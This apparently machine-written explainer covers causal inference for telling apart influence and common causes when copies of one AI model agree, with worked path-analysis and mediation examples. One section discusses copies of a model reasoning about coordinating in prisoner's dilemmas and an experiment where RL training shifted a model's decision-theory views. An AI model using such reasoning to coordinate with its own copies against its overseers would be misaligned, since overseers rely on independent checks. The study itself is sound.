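# Separating causal influence from common cause in the agreement between copies of one AI model

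## Why copies of one model agree

Companies run many copies of one AI model at the same time, and the copies often behave alike, down to making the same mistakes. Sometimes the reason is causal influence, meaning that one copy has affected another, for example by sending it a message. But copies can also behave alike without any contact, because they are the same program and respond in the same way to the same input. The shared program and shared input are then common causes of the agreement. Real cases often involve both causal influence and common causes. Working out how much each contributes is a task for causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of changing something.

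### Models, instances and contexts

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers the developer sets during training. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. Two instances of one model have identical weights but may have different contexts. An instance's context is its entire input when it produces an output: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever operates the product), user messages, results from tools such as a web search, and any notes the software retrieves from memory. An agent is an instance that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs programs.

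The software that runs the model generates text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the context and repeating. Two instances with the same weights and the same context have the same probabilities for the first token, but they can give different answers because the draws are random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

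Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical text. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80 different completions, which first diverged at around token 103. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with its load. The batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model picks. When the engineers made the order of operations the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

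### One mistake, two explanations

Suppose two coding agents, both instances of one model, work on the same project and pass the arguments of a library function in the same wrong order. The same faulty code could arise in several ways. The first agent may have written the wrong order into a shared notes file, and the second agent may have had that note in its context when it wrote its own code. Or the second agent may never have opened the file, and both made the mistake because the same weights, given the same unclear documentation, made the same misreading likely. The second agent may also have read the note but would have made the mistake without it.

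Anthropic ran into this problem in practice when it had many Claude agents write a C compiler in parallel. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. InfoQ (2026) adds that Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, used no agent to coordinate the rest. In most cases, each agent took up the next most obvious problem. An agent that got stuck on a bug would often keep a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks.

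Both sources of similarity were present in that project. The agents found the same bug because they had the same weights and were working on the same code, and the shared files let each agent change what the others worked on next. It is unclear from the accounts of the project how much of the agents' similar behaviour came from each source.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows variables as points, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the chain from the first agent's output to the note to the second agent's output. A common cause is a variable with a directed path to each of two others, where neither path runs through the other variable. The unclear documentation is a common cause of the two agents' code because it affects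 each separately.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the standard definition of an intervention on a causal graph. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it, and the product of these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values. An intervention, written do(A = a), removes A's distribution from the product, fixes A at the value a, and leaves the other distributions unchanged. It may change variables downstream of A, but it does not change the causes of A.

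Observing an output is different from setting it. If A and B are the outputs of two copies, then P(B = b | A = a) is the probability that the second copy outputs b, given that the first was observed to output a. It reflects every connection between the two outputs, including their common causes. P(B = b | do(A = a)) is the probability that the second copy outputs b when someone has overwritten the first copy's output with a. Overwriting A can change this probability only through directed paths from A to B. Isolated copies can't affect each other, so there are no such paths between them and the probability stays the same.

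Whether one copy influences another also depends on what the intervention changes. MacDermott and colleagues show this with the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against another agent with identical source code. If the intervention changes only how the code compiles on one side, the twin is unaffected, and the source code is a common cause of the two policies. If it changes how the code compiles everywhere, the twin's policy changes too, and the graph should include an arrow from one policy to the other. For copies of a language model, the first intervention corresponds to overwriting one instance's output, and the second to retraining the weights. Here, "one copy influences another" always refers to an intervention on one instance's output.

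### Agreement and correlation

Agreement is how often two instances give the same output. Correlation is how much their outputs vary together over a stated set of situations, beyond what independent variation would produce. Two instances can agree often even when their outputs are uncorrelated. For example, if two isolated copies receive the same prompt and each answers X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1, both answer X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both answer Y with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. Their outputs are still uncorrelated, because seeing X from one copy leaves the probability of X from the other at 0.9.

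Suppose there is also a second prompt, on which each copy answers X with probability 0.1, and the two prompts come up equally often. The copies still agree 82% of the time on each prompt. Across the two prompts, each copy answers X half the time, so if their answers were independent, both would answer X in 25% of cases. They actually do so in (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of cases, and the correlation is 0.64. In general, if p(s) is the probability that a copy answers X in situation s, and the copies sample separately, the covariance of their outputs equals the variance of p(s) over the situations. If p(s) is the same everywhere, the covariance is zero, however often the copies agree.

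| Range of situations | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, X with probability 0.9, separate random draws | 82% | 0 |
| Two prompts equally often, X with probability 0.9 or 0.1, separate random draws | 82% | 0.64 |
| One prompt, X with probability 0.9, both copies using the same random seed, a new seed each time | 100% | 1 |
| One prompt, X with certainty | 100% | None, since nothing varies |

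In the two-prompt case, observing an output and setting it also lead to different predictions. Someone who sees X from the first copy, but not the prompt, can infer that the prompt was probably the one that favours X, and should expect X from the second copy with probability 0.82. If they instead overwrite the first copy's output with X, the probability for the second copy stays at 0.5.

The two programs in the last row of the table always give the same output, but their outputs are statistically independent. Jonathan Richens, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, explained why in a discussion of causal models. If both outputs are certain, the probability of the pair is 1, and so is the product of the separate probabilities, which meets the definition of independence. The outputs can be correlated only if something that varies reaches both programs. In his example, someone copies a string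 of random bits to both programs, and the coin flips that produced the string are the common cause.

The variation can also come from a person's uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence for heads on the next, although one toss has no effect on another. To someone who already knows the bias, the first toss is no evidence about the next. Similarly, a person who does not know how a model responds to a certain prompt can learn from one copy's answer what another is likely to say. The range here is the ways the model might respond, as far as the person knows.

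In real data, the correlation between copies' errors depends heavily on the range of questions over which it is measured. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 estimation questions and collected about 350 answers per question from each model, all before any copy had seen another's answer. Across the questions, the errors of two copies of one model correlated at 0.906. On a fixed question within a single run, the correlation lay between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. The figures differ because some questions mislead every copy of a model in the same direction. When the question is fixed, this shared error is constant, and the copies' answers vary only through their separate random draws.

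The value also varied with the set of questions. It was 0.887 on 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and 0.733 on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a single correlation for agents with the same base model and prompt, averaged over tasks and pairs of instances. Such an average holds for the tasks it was computed from and may be far off for others. Anyone who claims that copies are correlated therefore has to say which tasks the claim covers.

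### Channels and common factors

A channel is a route by which one instance can affect another. The plainest kind is a message. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, covers the case of one Claude instance that sends instructions to others and gets their outputs back. Shared memory is a second channel, in which one instance saves a note and the software later places it in another instance's context. Instances can also affect each other through a shared environment, such as a code repository or a web page that one of them changes and another reads. An agent that overwrites a file influences every agent that later opens it, without needing to address any of them.

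The common factors include the weights, the system prompt, any other shared input, and the random seed, if the operator reuses one. The weights normally stay constant, so they produce no correlation by themselves, but they turn variation in a shared input into matching variation in the outputs. Even a small difference in the wording of a shared prompt can make outputs correlate without anyone noticing. Some of the runs in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment used different versions of the prompt, and all copies in a team had the same version. Before the researchers allowed for this, teammates' errors on a fixed question correlated at up to 0.65, although no copy could have influenced another.

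*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula that separates two common factors when several agents extract a quantity from the same evidence. Let σ² be the variance of the error in the evidence, ν² the variance of the error each agent adds, and γ the correlation between the errors two agents add because they share a base model. The correlation between two agents' total errors is then (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²). If σ² and ν² are equal and γ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.75. If γ were zero, it would still be 0.5, because both agents rely on the same flawed evidence. Adding more agents averages away only the part of the error that is separate for each, so together they are never more accurate than one source with error variance σ² + γν².

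Models can agree strongly without having identical weights. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Because this figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, it is a different measure from the correlations above.

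Some things, such as a shared file, can be either a channel or a common factor. The file is a common factor if a human wrote it before the work began, a channel if one of the copies wrote it, and partly each if both a human and a copy have edited it. Channels and common factors can also operate at the same time. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that agents from the same model family often succeeded and failed together, and that the correlations were often higher when the agents communicated in a chain or a debate than when they answered separately. The correlations were much stronger on two tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness than on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

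### Why the division matters

To stop copies from repeating a mistake, an operator has to know why they repeat it. If one copy misled another, it helps to correct the note or close the channel that carried the mistake. That does nothing if both copies would have gone wrong anyway. The operator then has to vary the model, the prompt or the task, as Carlini did when he assigned agents to separate projects if they were likely to hit the same bug. Common causes also make copies less useful as checks on each other. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how well models inferred the hidden traits of teammates in cooperative tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time, and three copies of it were all wrong about the same teammate 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened 0.15% of the time.

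The division also matters to a copy that has to choose an action while other copies face the same choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, and ranks acts by expected utility under an intervention, E[U | do(D = d)], where U is the value of the outcome and D the decision. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates, and uses the conditional expectation E[U | D = d]. The theories disagree in the Prisoner's Dilemma between isolated twins who think alike. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because cooperating does not cause the twin to cooperate. If the twins also had a channel between them, causal decision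 theory would count only the part of their correlation that runs through it, so the size of that part can decide what the theory recommends.

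## Path analysis: dividing one correlation into parts

Path analysis divides the correlation between two variables into contributions from the routes that connect them on a causal graph. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed its central rule in 1921. When the variables are the outputs of two copies of a model, there are two kinds of route. A directed path runs from one output to the other through a channel, such as a message. A common-cause path runs backwards from one output to something that affects both copies, such as their prompt, and then forwards to the other output.

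Path analysis starts with a causal graph. The same data can fit many different causal patterns (Columbia Public Health, *Path Analysis*), so the graph's arrows have to come from theory. For copies of a model, much of that theory is knowledge of the software, since an operator usually knows which instances can send messages to which. Knowing where the arrows go does not guarantee that the operator can estimate their strengths from logs.

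### An example with two framings and a message

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. The prompt gives the game a friendly or a hostile framing with equal probability, and both copies see the same framing. A copy that chooses for itself cooperates with probability 0.9 under the friendly framing and 0.1 under the hostile one. A always chooses for itself and then sends its choice to B. B copies A's choice with probability 0.25, whatever that choice is, and otherwise chooses for itself with its own random draw.

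The graph has arrows from the framing to A, from the framing to B, and from A to B. A and B always agree when B copies A, and they agree 82% of the time when it doesn't, as isolated copies with these probabilities would. Overall agreement is therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 82% = 86.5%. Each copy cooperates half the time across the two framings, so the correlation is twice the agreement minus one, or 2 × 0.865 − 1 = 0.73.

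### Wright's rule

A path coefficient is the amount by which the variable at an arrow's head changes when the variable at its tail rises by one unit and all other variables stay the same. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, sets out Wright's rule for standardised variables, which have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The correlation between two of these variables is the sum of the contributions from the paths that connect them, and each path contributes the product of its coefficients. A path can follow arrows forwards or backwards, but the sum leaves out any path with a collider, which is a variable where two arrows meet head to head.

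In the example, let S be the framing, and let A and B also stand for the two copies' choices. Call the coefficient from S to A γ, the coefficient from S to B β, and the coefficient from A to B α. The standardised equations are

A = γS + U_A

B = αA + βS + U_B

Here U_A and U_B stand for everything else that affects each choice, which in this case is the copies' separate random draws. U_A is uncorrelated with S, and U_B is uncorrelated with both S and A. Now multiply the second equation by A and average over many runs. Because the variables are standardised, the average of A × B is the correlation between A and B, the average of A × A is 1, and the average of S × A is γ. The average of U_B × A is zero. The result is

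corr(A, B) = α + βγ

The term α is the direct effect of A on B, and βγ is the contribution of the common cause.

Changing the framing from hostile to friendly raises A's probability of cooperating from 0.1 to 0.9, so γ = 0.8. B chooses for itself three quarters of the time, so β = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The message's coefficient is α = 0.25. If the three variables are coded 0 and 1, each has variance 0.25, so standardising them leaves the coefficients unchanged. The correlation is 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, the same figure as from counting agreements.

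The rule also works for variables in their original units if one multiplies each path's product by the variance of its root, the variable with no arrow into it along that path (Peña, 2020, *Towards Conditional Path Analysis*). The root is A for the direct path and S for the common-cause path. The covariance is therefore 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.1825, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.73 again.

The rule for linear equations is exact here, even though the model picks one of two options at random, because B's probability of cooperating is a linear function of A and S, namely 0.075 + 0.25A + 0.6S. The message has the same effect under both framings, an assumption Pearl calls effect homogeneity. He warns that it may rule out applications to populations whose members react very differently. A copy that responded to messages only under the friendly framing would violate it.

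Columbia Public Health uses the standard term "spurious" for an association that comes from a common cause, and other authors call it confounding. The association is still real and still helps predict one copy's choice from the other's.

The two terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose a quarter of the time B does the opposite of what A did, instead of copying it. Then α is −0.25, and the correlation is −0.25 + 0.48 = 0.23. The copies still tend to act alike even though the message makes them less likely to, and within either framing their choices are negatively correlated. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes sign once a third variable is held constant, and Pearl derives it from the same formula. Dividing the correlation into shares makes little sense here, because the common-cause term is more than twice the total.

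The condition about colliders matters when copies write to the same place. If A and B both edit a file that neither of them reads, the path through the file adds nothing to their correlation. But an analyst can create a correlation by selecting runs based on the file's contents. For example, suppose two isolated copies each cooperate independently with probability 0.5, and the analyst keeps only the runs in which at least one cooperated. Three equally likely outcomes remain, and the copies' choices correlate at −0.5. Neither influence nor a common cause produced this correlation. Pearl discusses it as selection bias. Dividing a correlation into causal and common-cause parts is safe only if the analyst has not chosen the runs by their results.

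### The law of total covariance

Wright's rule assumes linear equations. The law of total covariance does not, and it holds for any two variables with finite variances and any set of common factors S:

Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | S)] + Cov(E[A | S], E[B | S])

The first term is the covariance between the copies' outputs within a situation, such as one framing, averaged over situations. The second is the covariance between the copies' average outputs across situations. For isolated copies that make separate random draws, the first term is zero, so all the covariance comes from the second.

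In the example, B cooperates with probability 0.9 under the friendly framing and 0.1 under the hostile one, just as A does, because a choice copied from A comes from the same probabilities. The covariance between framings is therefore 0.16. Within either framing, A's choice has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B copies A's choice a quarter of the time, so the covariance within a framing is 0.09 / 4 = 0.0225. Dividing both covariances by 0.25, the total variance of each copy's choice, gives 0.64 between framings and 0.09 within them, which add up to the correlation of 0.73.

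Wright's rule and the law of total covariance give the same total, 0.73, but divide it differently. Wright's rule gives 0.25 for the message and 0.48 for the framing, while the law of total covariance gives 0.09 and 0.64. The strength of the message is the same in both calculations, and A and B correlate at exactly 0.25 within each framing. But only 36% of the variance in A's choice arises within framings, so the message contributes 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09 under the law of total covariance.

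The other 64% of the variance in A's choice comes from the framing, and the message also carries this variation to B. When the friendly framing leads A to cooperate, B receives a message to cooperate but would probably have cooperated anyway. This part of the correlation is 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. Wright's rule counts it with the message because it travels along the arrow from A to B, while the law of total covariance counts it with the framing because it disappears when the framing stays constant.

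The within-situation term measures influence only if S includes every common cause. Suppose A and B were isolated but used the same random seed, so that their correlation was 1. If an analyst included only the framing in S, the law would divide this correlation into 0.64 between framings and 0.36 within them. The 0.36 would look like influence, even though neither copy could affect the other. If S also included the seed, the within-situation term would be zero.

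### The overlap between message and framing

An operator could try to separate the two causes by experiment, removing the message in some runs and the shared framing in others. B always chooses for itself when there is no message. Without the shared framing, B gets a framing picked at random, independently of A's, but still copies A a quarter of the time.

| | Both copies see the same framing | Each copy sees its own random framing |
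|---|---|---|
| A sends its choice to B | 0.73 (86.5% agreement) | 0.25 (62.5% agreement) |
| No message | 0.64 (82% agreement) | 0 (50% agreement) |

Removing the message lowers the correlation from 0.73 to 0.64, a fall of 0.09. Removing the shared framing lowers it to 0.25, a fall of 0.48. The two falls add up to only 0.57. The remaining 0.16 is the overlap, the part that either source alone would have produced, so that it survives when an operator removes just one of them. The full division is

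0.73 = 0.09 (message only) + 0.48 (common cause only) + 0.16 (overlap)

In 1,000 runs with the message and the shared framing, the copies agree in 865. Independent choices would agree in 500, which leaves 365 extra agreements. B copies A in 250 runs, so they agree in all of these. Chance would have produced agreement in 125 of them, and the shared framing would have added another 80, so only the remaining 45 agreements depend on the message. In the other 750 runs, B chooses for itself. Chance would produce agreement in 375 of them, and the framing adds 240. Each extra agreement in 1,000 runs adds 0.002 to the correlation, so the 45, 80 and 240 runs contribute 0.09, 0.16 and 0.48.

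More generally, let c be the probability that B copies A, and r the correlation the two copies would have without the message. If both copies choose each option equally often overall, the correlation with the message is c + r − cr. The message-only part is c(1 − r), the common-cause-only part is r(1 − c), and the overlap is cr. The overlap is zero only if c or r is zero, and then all the methods give the same answer. The overlap is larger when the copies already behave alike. For instance, if one copy in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data had adopted another's estimate a quarter of the time, the correlation across questions would have risen only from 0.906 to about 0.93, although the path through the message would have accounted for 0.25 of that 0.93.

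"The share due to messages" can therefore mean either how much the correlation would fall without the channel (0.09, or 12% of the total) or how strongly A's choice affects B's (0.25, or 34% of the total). The second figure is also the correlation the message would produce if the copies had no framing in common. Splitting the overlap evenly would give 0.17, but that figure would not predict the effect of either closing the channel or changing A's choice.

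The same ambiguity has caused problems in medical statistics. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders on mobile health diagnostic*, studied software that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from phone sensors. Age affects both disease risk and the way people walk, so the software may partly detect age. An earlier method, which Chaibub Neto helped propose, shuffled the diagnoses among people in the same category of the confounder, such as the same age group, and took the association that remained as the confounder's contribution. For copies of a model, the equivalent is to shuffle A's choices among runs with the same framing.

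Chaibub Neto and colleagues used Wright's rule to show what correlation remains after the shuffle. In the example's notation, it is βγ + αγ², or 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64. They call this a biased estimate of the confounder's contribution alone, because the extra term αγ² also depends on the direct effect. It is biased if the target is Wright's common-cause term of 0.48. But 0.64 is also the correct prediction for the correlation after the message is removed, so an operator who wants that prediction needs the extra term.

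### Replacing the message in non-linear models

Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models*, extend Wright's rule to causal models of any mathematical form. They suppose that A makes its choice as usual, but everything downstream of A responds as if A had made some fixed choice. In the example, B would receive a message to cooperate whatever A did. Any covariance that remains between A's actual choice and B's must come from common causes. They call this the spurious covariance, and the causal covariance is the original covariance minus it.

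With a fixed message, B's choices still vary with the framing in the three quarters of runs in which B decides for itself. The remaining covariance is 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12. Dividing this by 0.25, as before, gives a common-cause part of 0.48 and leaves a causal part of 0.25. These are Wright's figures. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that in a linear model the answer is the same whichever fixed choice one uses.

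In a non-linear model, the causal part can depend on which message is held fixed. Suppose B follows messages to defect with probability 0.25 and ignores messages to cooperate. The correlation between the copies is then about 0.69, whichever message is fixed. If the fixed message is "cooperate", B always decides for itself, and the causal part is about 0.05. If the fixed message is "defect", B follows it a quarter of the time, and the causal part is about 0.21. Zhang and Bareinboim suggest avoiding this arbitrary choice by drawing the replacement message at random from A's overall distribution, which gives about 0.13 for the causal part and 0.56 for the common cause.

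Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, also uses random replacements and compares them to audit studies of discrimination, in which researchers might send employers résumés with randomly varied names. This changes the information the employer receives but not any applicant's actual background. Similarly, one can change the message B reads without changing A's choice.

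Díaz draws the replacement from the distribution of A given the common causes. With copies of a model, this amounts to a replay: the operator runs the same weights on A's prompt again and passes the new choice to B. Let B* be what B chooses after it receives the replacement. The covariance then divides into

Cov(A, B) = Cov(A, B − B*) + Cov(A, B*)

Díaz calls the first term causal influence and the second confounding. The causal term is zero when A has no influence on B, positive when raising A always raises B, and negative when raising A always lowers B. Díaz also proves that, if S includes all the common causes, the two terms equal those of the law of total covariance, which gives this long-known identity a causal meaning. In the example, the causal influence is 0.09 and the confounding is 0.64.

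But Díaz also allows the replacement to depend on only some of the common causes. If the replay uses a framing picked at random instead of the one A saw, the replacement is in effect a coin flip. B then follows that coin flip in a quarter of the runs, and the division becomes 0.25 and 0.48. Wright's rule and the law of total covariance therefore disagree because they differ in what B receives in place of A's message.

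| What B receives in place of A's message | Common-cause part | Causal part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so B always chooses for itself | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| A replayed choice under the same framing | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| A replayed choice under a random framing | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| The same fixed choice in every run | 0.48 | 0.25 |

If B receives nothing or a replay under the same framing, the framing still affects its choice in every run, and the overlap remains. If B receives a random or fixed choice, the framing has no effect in the runs in which B follows the message, and the overlap disappears. If there are several channels, replacing the content of each one separately divides the causal part further.

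### Sources of the common-cause part

Two copies may share many inputs, and an operator may want to know which of them makes the copies alike. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, offer a way to divide the common-cause part among its sources. They work with probabilities instead of covariances, and start from the difference between observing a value and setting it:

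P(B = 1 | A = 1) − P(B = 1 | do(A = 1))

Here 1 stands for cooperating. Someone who sees A cooperate should expect B to cooperate with probability 0.865. If they instead set A's choice to cooperate, the probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is 0.24 lower. For defection, the probabilities that B cooperates are 0.135 and 0.375, a difference of −0.24. Seeing A cooperate instead of defect therefore raises the probability that B cooperates by 0.73. As in Wright's figures, 0.25 of this is the effect of A's choice and 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 comes from the common cause.

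The difference arises because A's choice is evidence about the framing. Plecko and Bareinboim block this inference for one source at a time. They keep that source's probabilities at their original values, as if A's choice were no evidence about it, and calculate how much the prediction for B changes. They then do the same for the next source, keeping the earlier ones blocked. When they have blocked the inference for every source, the prediction equals the one for an intervention, so the changes add up to the whole difference.

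The method has been applied to data on COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict whether people will reoffend. The probability of a high-risk prediction was 0.026 lower for people observed to be white than when race was set to white in the causal model. Sex accounted for 0.004 of this difference and age for 0.022, or about 85%.

These figures can depend on the order in which one blocks the sources. Suppose the copies' system prompt states whether blue or green marks a friendly game, and the game prompt comes in one of the two colours. All four combinations are equally likely, and the framing is friendly when the colours match. If one first blocks the inference about the system prompt, the prediction for B stays at 0.865, because the game prompt can still make the framing friendly or not. Blocking the inference about the game prompt then lowers it to 0.625, so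 one attributes the whole drop of 0.24 to the game prompt. In the opposite order, one attributes it all to the system prompt. Neither attribution is wrong, since the copies share a framing only if they share both inputs.

The same difficulty arises in asking how much of the correlation is due to the copies' identical weights. The common-cause term in Wright's formula is the product of γ and β, which measure how A and B respectively respond to the framing. If the copies keep the same weights but see independent framings, this term falls from 0.48 to zero. It also falls to zero if they see the same framing but B runs on a different model that, when it decides for itself, cooperates half the time under either framing, because β is then zero.

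Removing either the similarity in weights or the similarity in inputs therefore removes the entire 0.48. It cannot be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided between its width and height. Identical weights are not strictly necessary, because a different model that responded to the framing in the same way would also leave the term at 0.48.

A's and B's framings may also be correlated without being identical. If their correlation is ρ, the common-cause path runs from A back to its own framing, across to B's framing and on to B. This path contributes 0.8 × ρ × 0.6 = 0.48ρ, so the total correlation is 0.25 + 0.48ρ. If B sees the same framing as A in 80% of runs and the opposite one in the rest, ρ is 0.6 and the total is about 0.54. An operator who varies the prompts slightly may therefore weaken the common-cause part without removing it.

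### A prisoner's dilemma between the copies

Suppose that in the game between A and B, a copy that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other copy 2, and that each copy tries to maximize only its own payoff. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2.

A's expected payoff is twice the probability that B cooperates, minus 1 if A cooperates. Suppose A's cooperation raises that probability by d, in whichever sense of "raises" A's decision theory uses. Cooperating is then worth 2d − 1 more than defecting, so A should cooperate only if d is above 0.5.

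For causal decision theory, d is 0.25, the effect of setting A's choice. For evidential decision theory, d is 0.73 if A does not know its framing.

| How A reasons | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Evidential, framing unknown | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Evidential, framing known to be friendly | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Evidential, framing known to be hostile | −0.35 | 0.15 |

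A causal reasoner defects, and an evidential reasoner who does not know the framing cooperates. But once an evidential reasoner knows its framing, its own choice is no longer evidence about B's prompt. Only the message still connects the two choices, so d falls to 0.25, and the evidential reasoner defects too. The 0.09 from the law of total covariance is the wrong figure for either theory, because it reflects how much A's choice varies within a framing, while the decision depends on what follows if A chooses one option instead of the other.

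Unlike A, B sends no message, so d is zero for a causal reasoner in B's place. For an evidential reasoner, d is 0.73 until B reads A's message and learns what A did, after which it is also zero.

Reading its own prompt removes the evidence a copy's choice gives about the other copy's choice only if the copy also knows how likely it is to cooperate on that prompt. Suppose an isolated copy considers every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its uncertainty then works like a random framing. The variance of the probability is 1/12 and the variance of the choice is 1/4, so d is 1/3 and an evidential reasoner defects. If the copy is instead sure that it either always or never cooperates on this prompt, but does not know which, d is 1 and it cooperates. Adding the message from the example to the uniform case gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, which makes cooperating and defecting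 equally good.

Theories such as functional decision theory instead select the shared policy that would have the best results if every copy followed it.

### Training a model in such games

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether training in games of this kind changes how a model thinks about decision theory. They used Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 and 32 prompts, each describing a one-round prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. Some games used the payoffs above, and in others a lone defector got 10 points instead of 2. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher scores more likely. At each step, they generated 16 responses to each prompt and scored each response by the average points it would earn against the others in its group. They reinforced each response according to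 how far its score was above or below the group's average.

This method favours defection even though both copies would do better if both cooperated. If 90% of responses in a large group cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.8 on average and a defector 1.8, while the group's average is 0.9. Groups with more cooperators have higher averages, but the method subtracts the average, which removes this advantage. In terms of path analysis, each comparison is within a single prompt and between copies with no channel, where the correlation is zero.

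A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a more general reason why ordinary reinforcement learning might encourage causal reasoning. Given the policy, a model's actions are random draws that are not correlated in advance with anything in its environment, so any correlation between an action and later events comes from the action's causal effects. The commenter does not consider this a fundamental link with causal decision theory, and raises a possible exception in which twins have the same policy and someone also fixes the randomness. For example, if both copies used the same random seed, they would always make the same choice, and each would earn 1 point when they cooperated and nothing when they defected.

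After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when the researchers asked which decision theory is correct. They also gave it 130 test questions on which the theories can disagree. On 24 of them, its answer changed from one that only evidential decision theory supports to one that only causal decision theory supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. The researchers kept the games simple and chose settings that would reveal an effect with few resources. The result is therefore evidence that such training can shift a model's views, but not an estimate of how much the training of commercial models would shift them.

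## Mediation: dividing influence among messages, memory and environment

One copy can influence another through messages, shared memory and shared files at the same time. Causal mediation analysis divides an effect among the variables that carry it, called mediators. It applies only to the causal part of the correlation between copies, and starts from how copy B's choice changes when someone sets copy A's choice.

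### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose A and B are coding agents in the same repository, and A can build its part of a program on an old library or a new one. B can see A's code. A also sends B a status message, which recommends the new library with probability 0.8 if A used it and 0.2 if A used the old one. B's probability of choosing the new library depends on both the code and the message:

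| | Message recommends the new library | Message does not |
|---|---|---|
| A used the new library | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A used the old library | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let 1 stand for the new library and 0 for the old one. M(a) is the message A would send if someone set its choice to a, and B(a, m) is what B would choose if someone set A's choice to a and the message to m. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, distinguishes four effects:

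Total effect = E[B(1, M(1))] − E[B(0, M(0))]

Controlled direct effect = E[B(1, m)] − E[B(0, m)]

Natural direct effect = E[B(1, M(0))] − E[B(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[B(0, M(1))] − E[B(0, M(0))]

"Direct" means by any route other than the mediator, which in this case is A's code.

If A uses the new library, B does too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If A uses the old one, B uses the new one with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, so the total effect is 0.54. The controlled direct effect is 0.5 if every message recommends the new library and 0.1 if none does. For the natural direct effect, A's code switches to the new library but the messages stay as they would have been under the old one, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. For the natural indirect effect, A's code keeps the old library and only the messages change. The probability of a recommendation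 rises by 0.6, and a recommendation raises the probability that B uses the new library by 0.2, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

These figures suit different practical questions. An operator who plans to replace every message with the same text needs the controlled direct effect for that text. If the messages will still vary but no longer depend on A's choice, the operator needs the natural direct effect. Pearl compares the natural indirect effect to a firm bluffing a competitor into believing it has made a decision. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot block the direct route.

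The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.30, which is 0.24 less than the total. The remaining 0.24 arises because the code and the message reinforce each other. It requires both routes, unlike the overlap between a message and a shared framing, which either source alone would have produced. Pearl shows that the total always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. If A's code stays on the new library and only the message reverts, B's probability falls by 0.36, so the total is 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54. The message therefore accounts for 0.12 if one adds its effect first and 0.36 if one removes it first. In a linear model the two figures are equal.

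### The cross-world assumption

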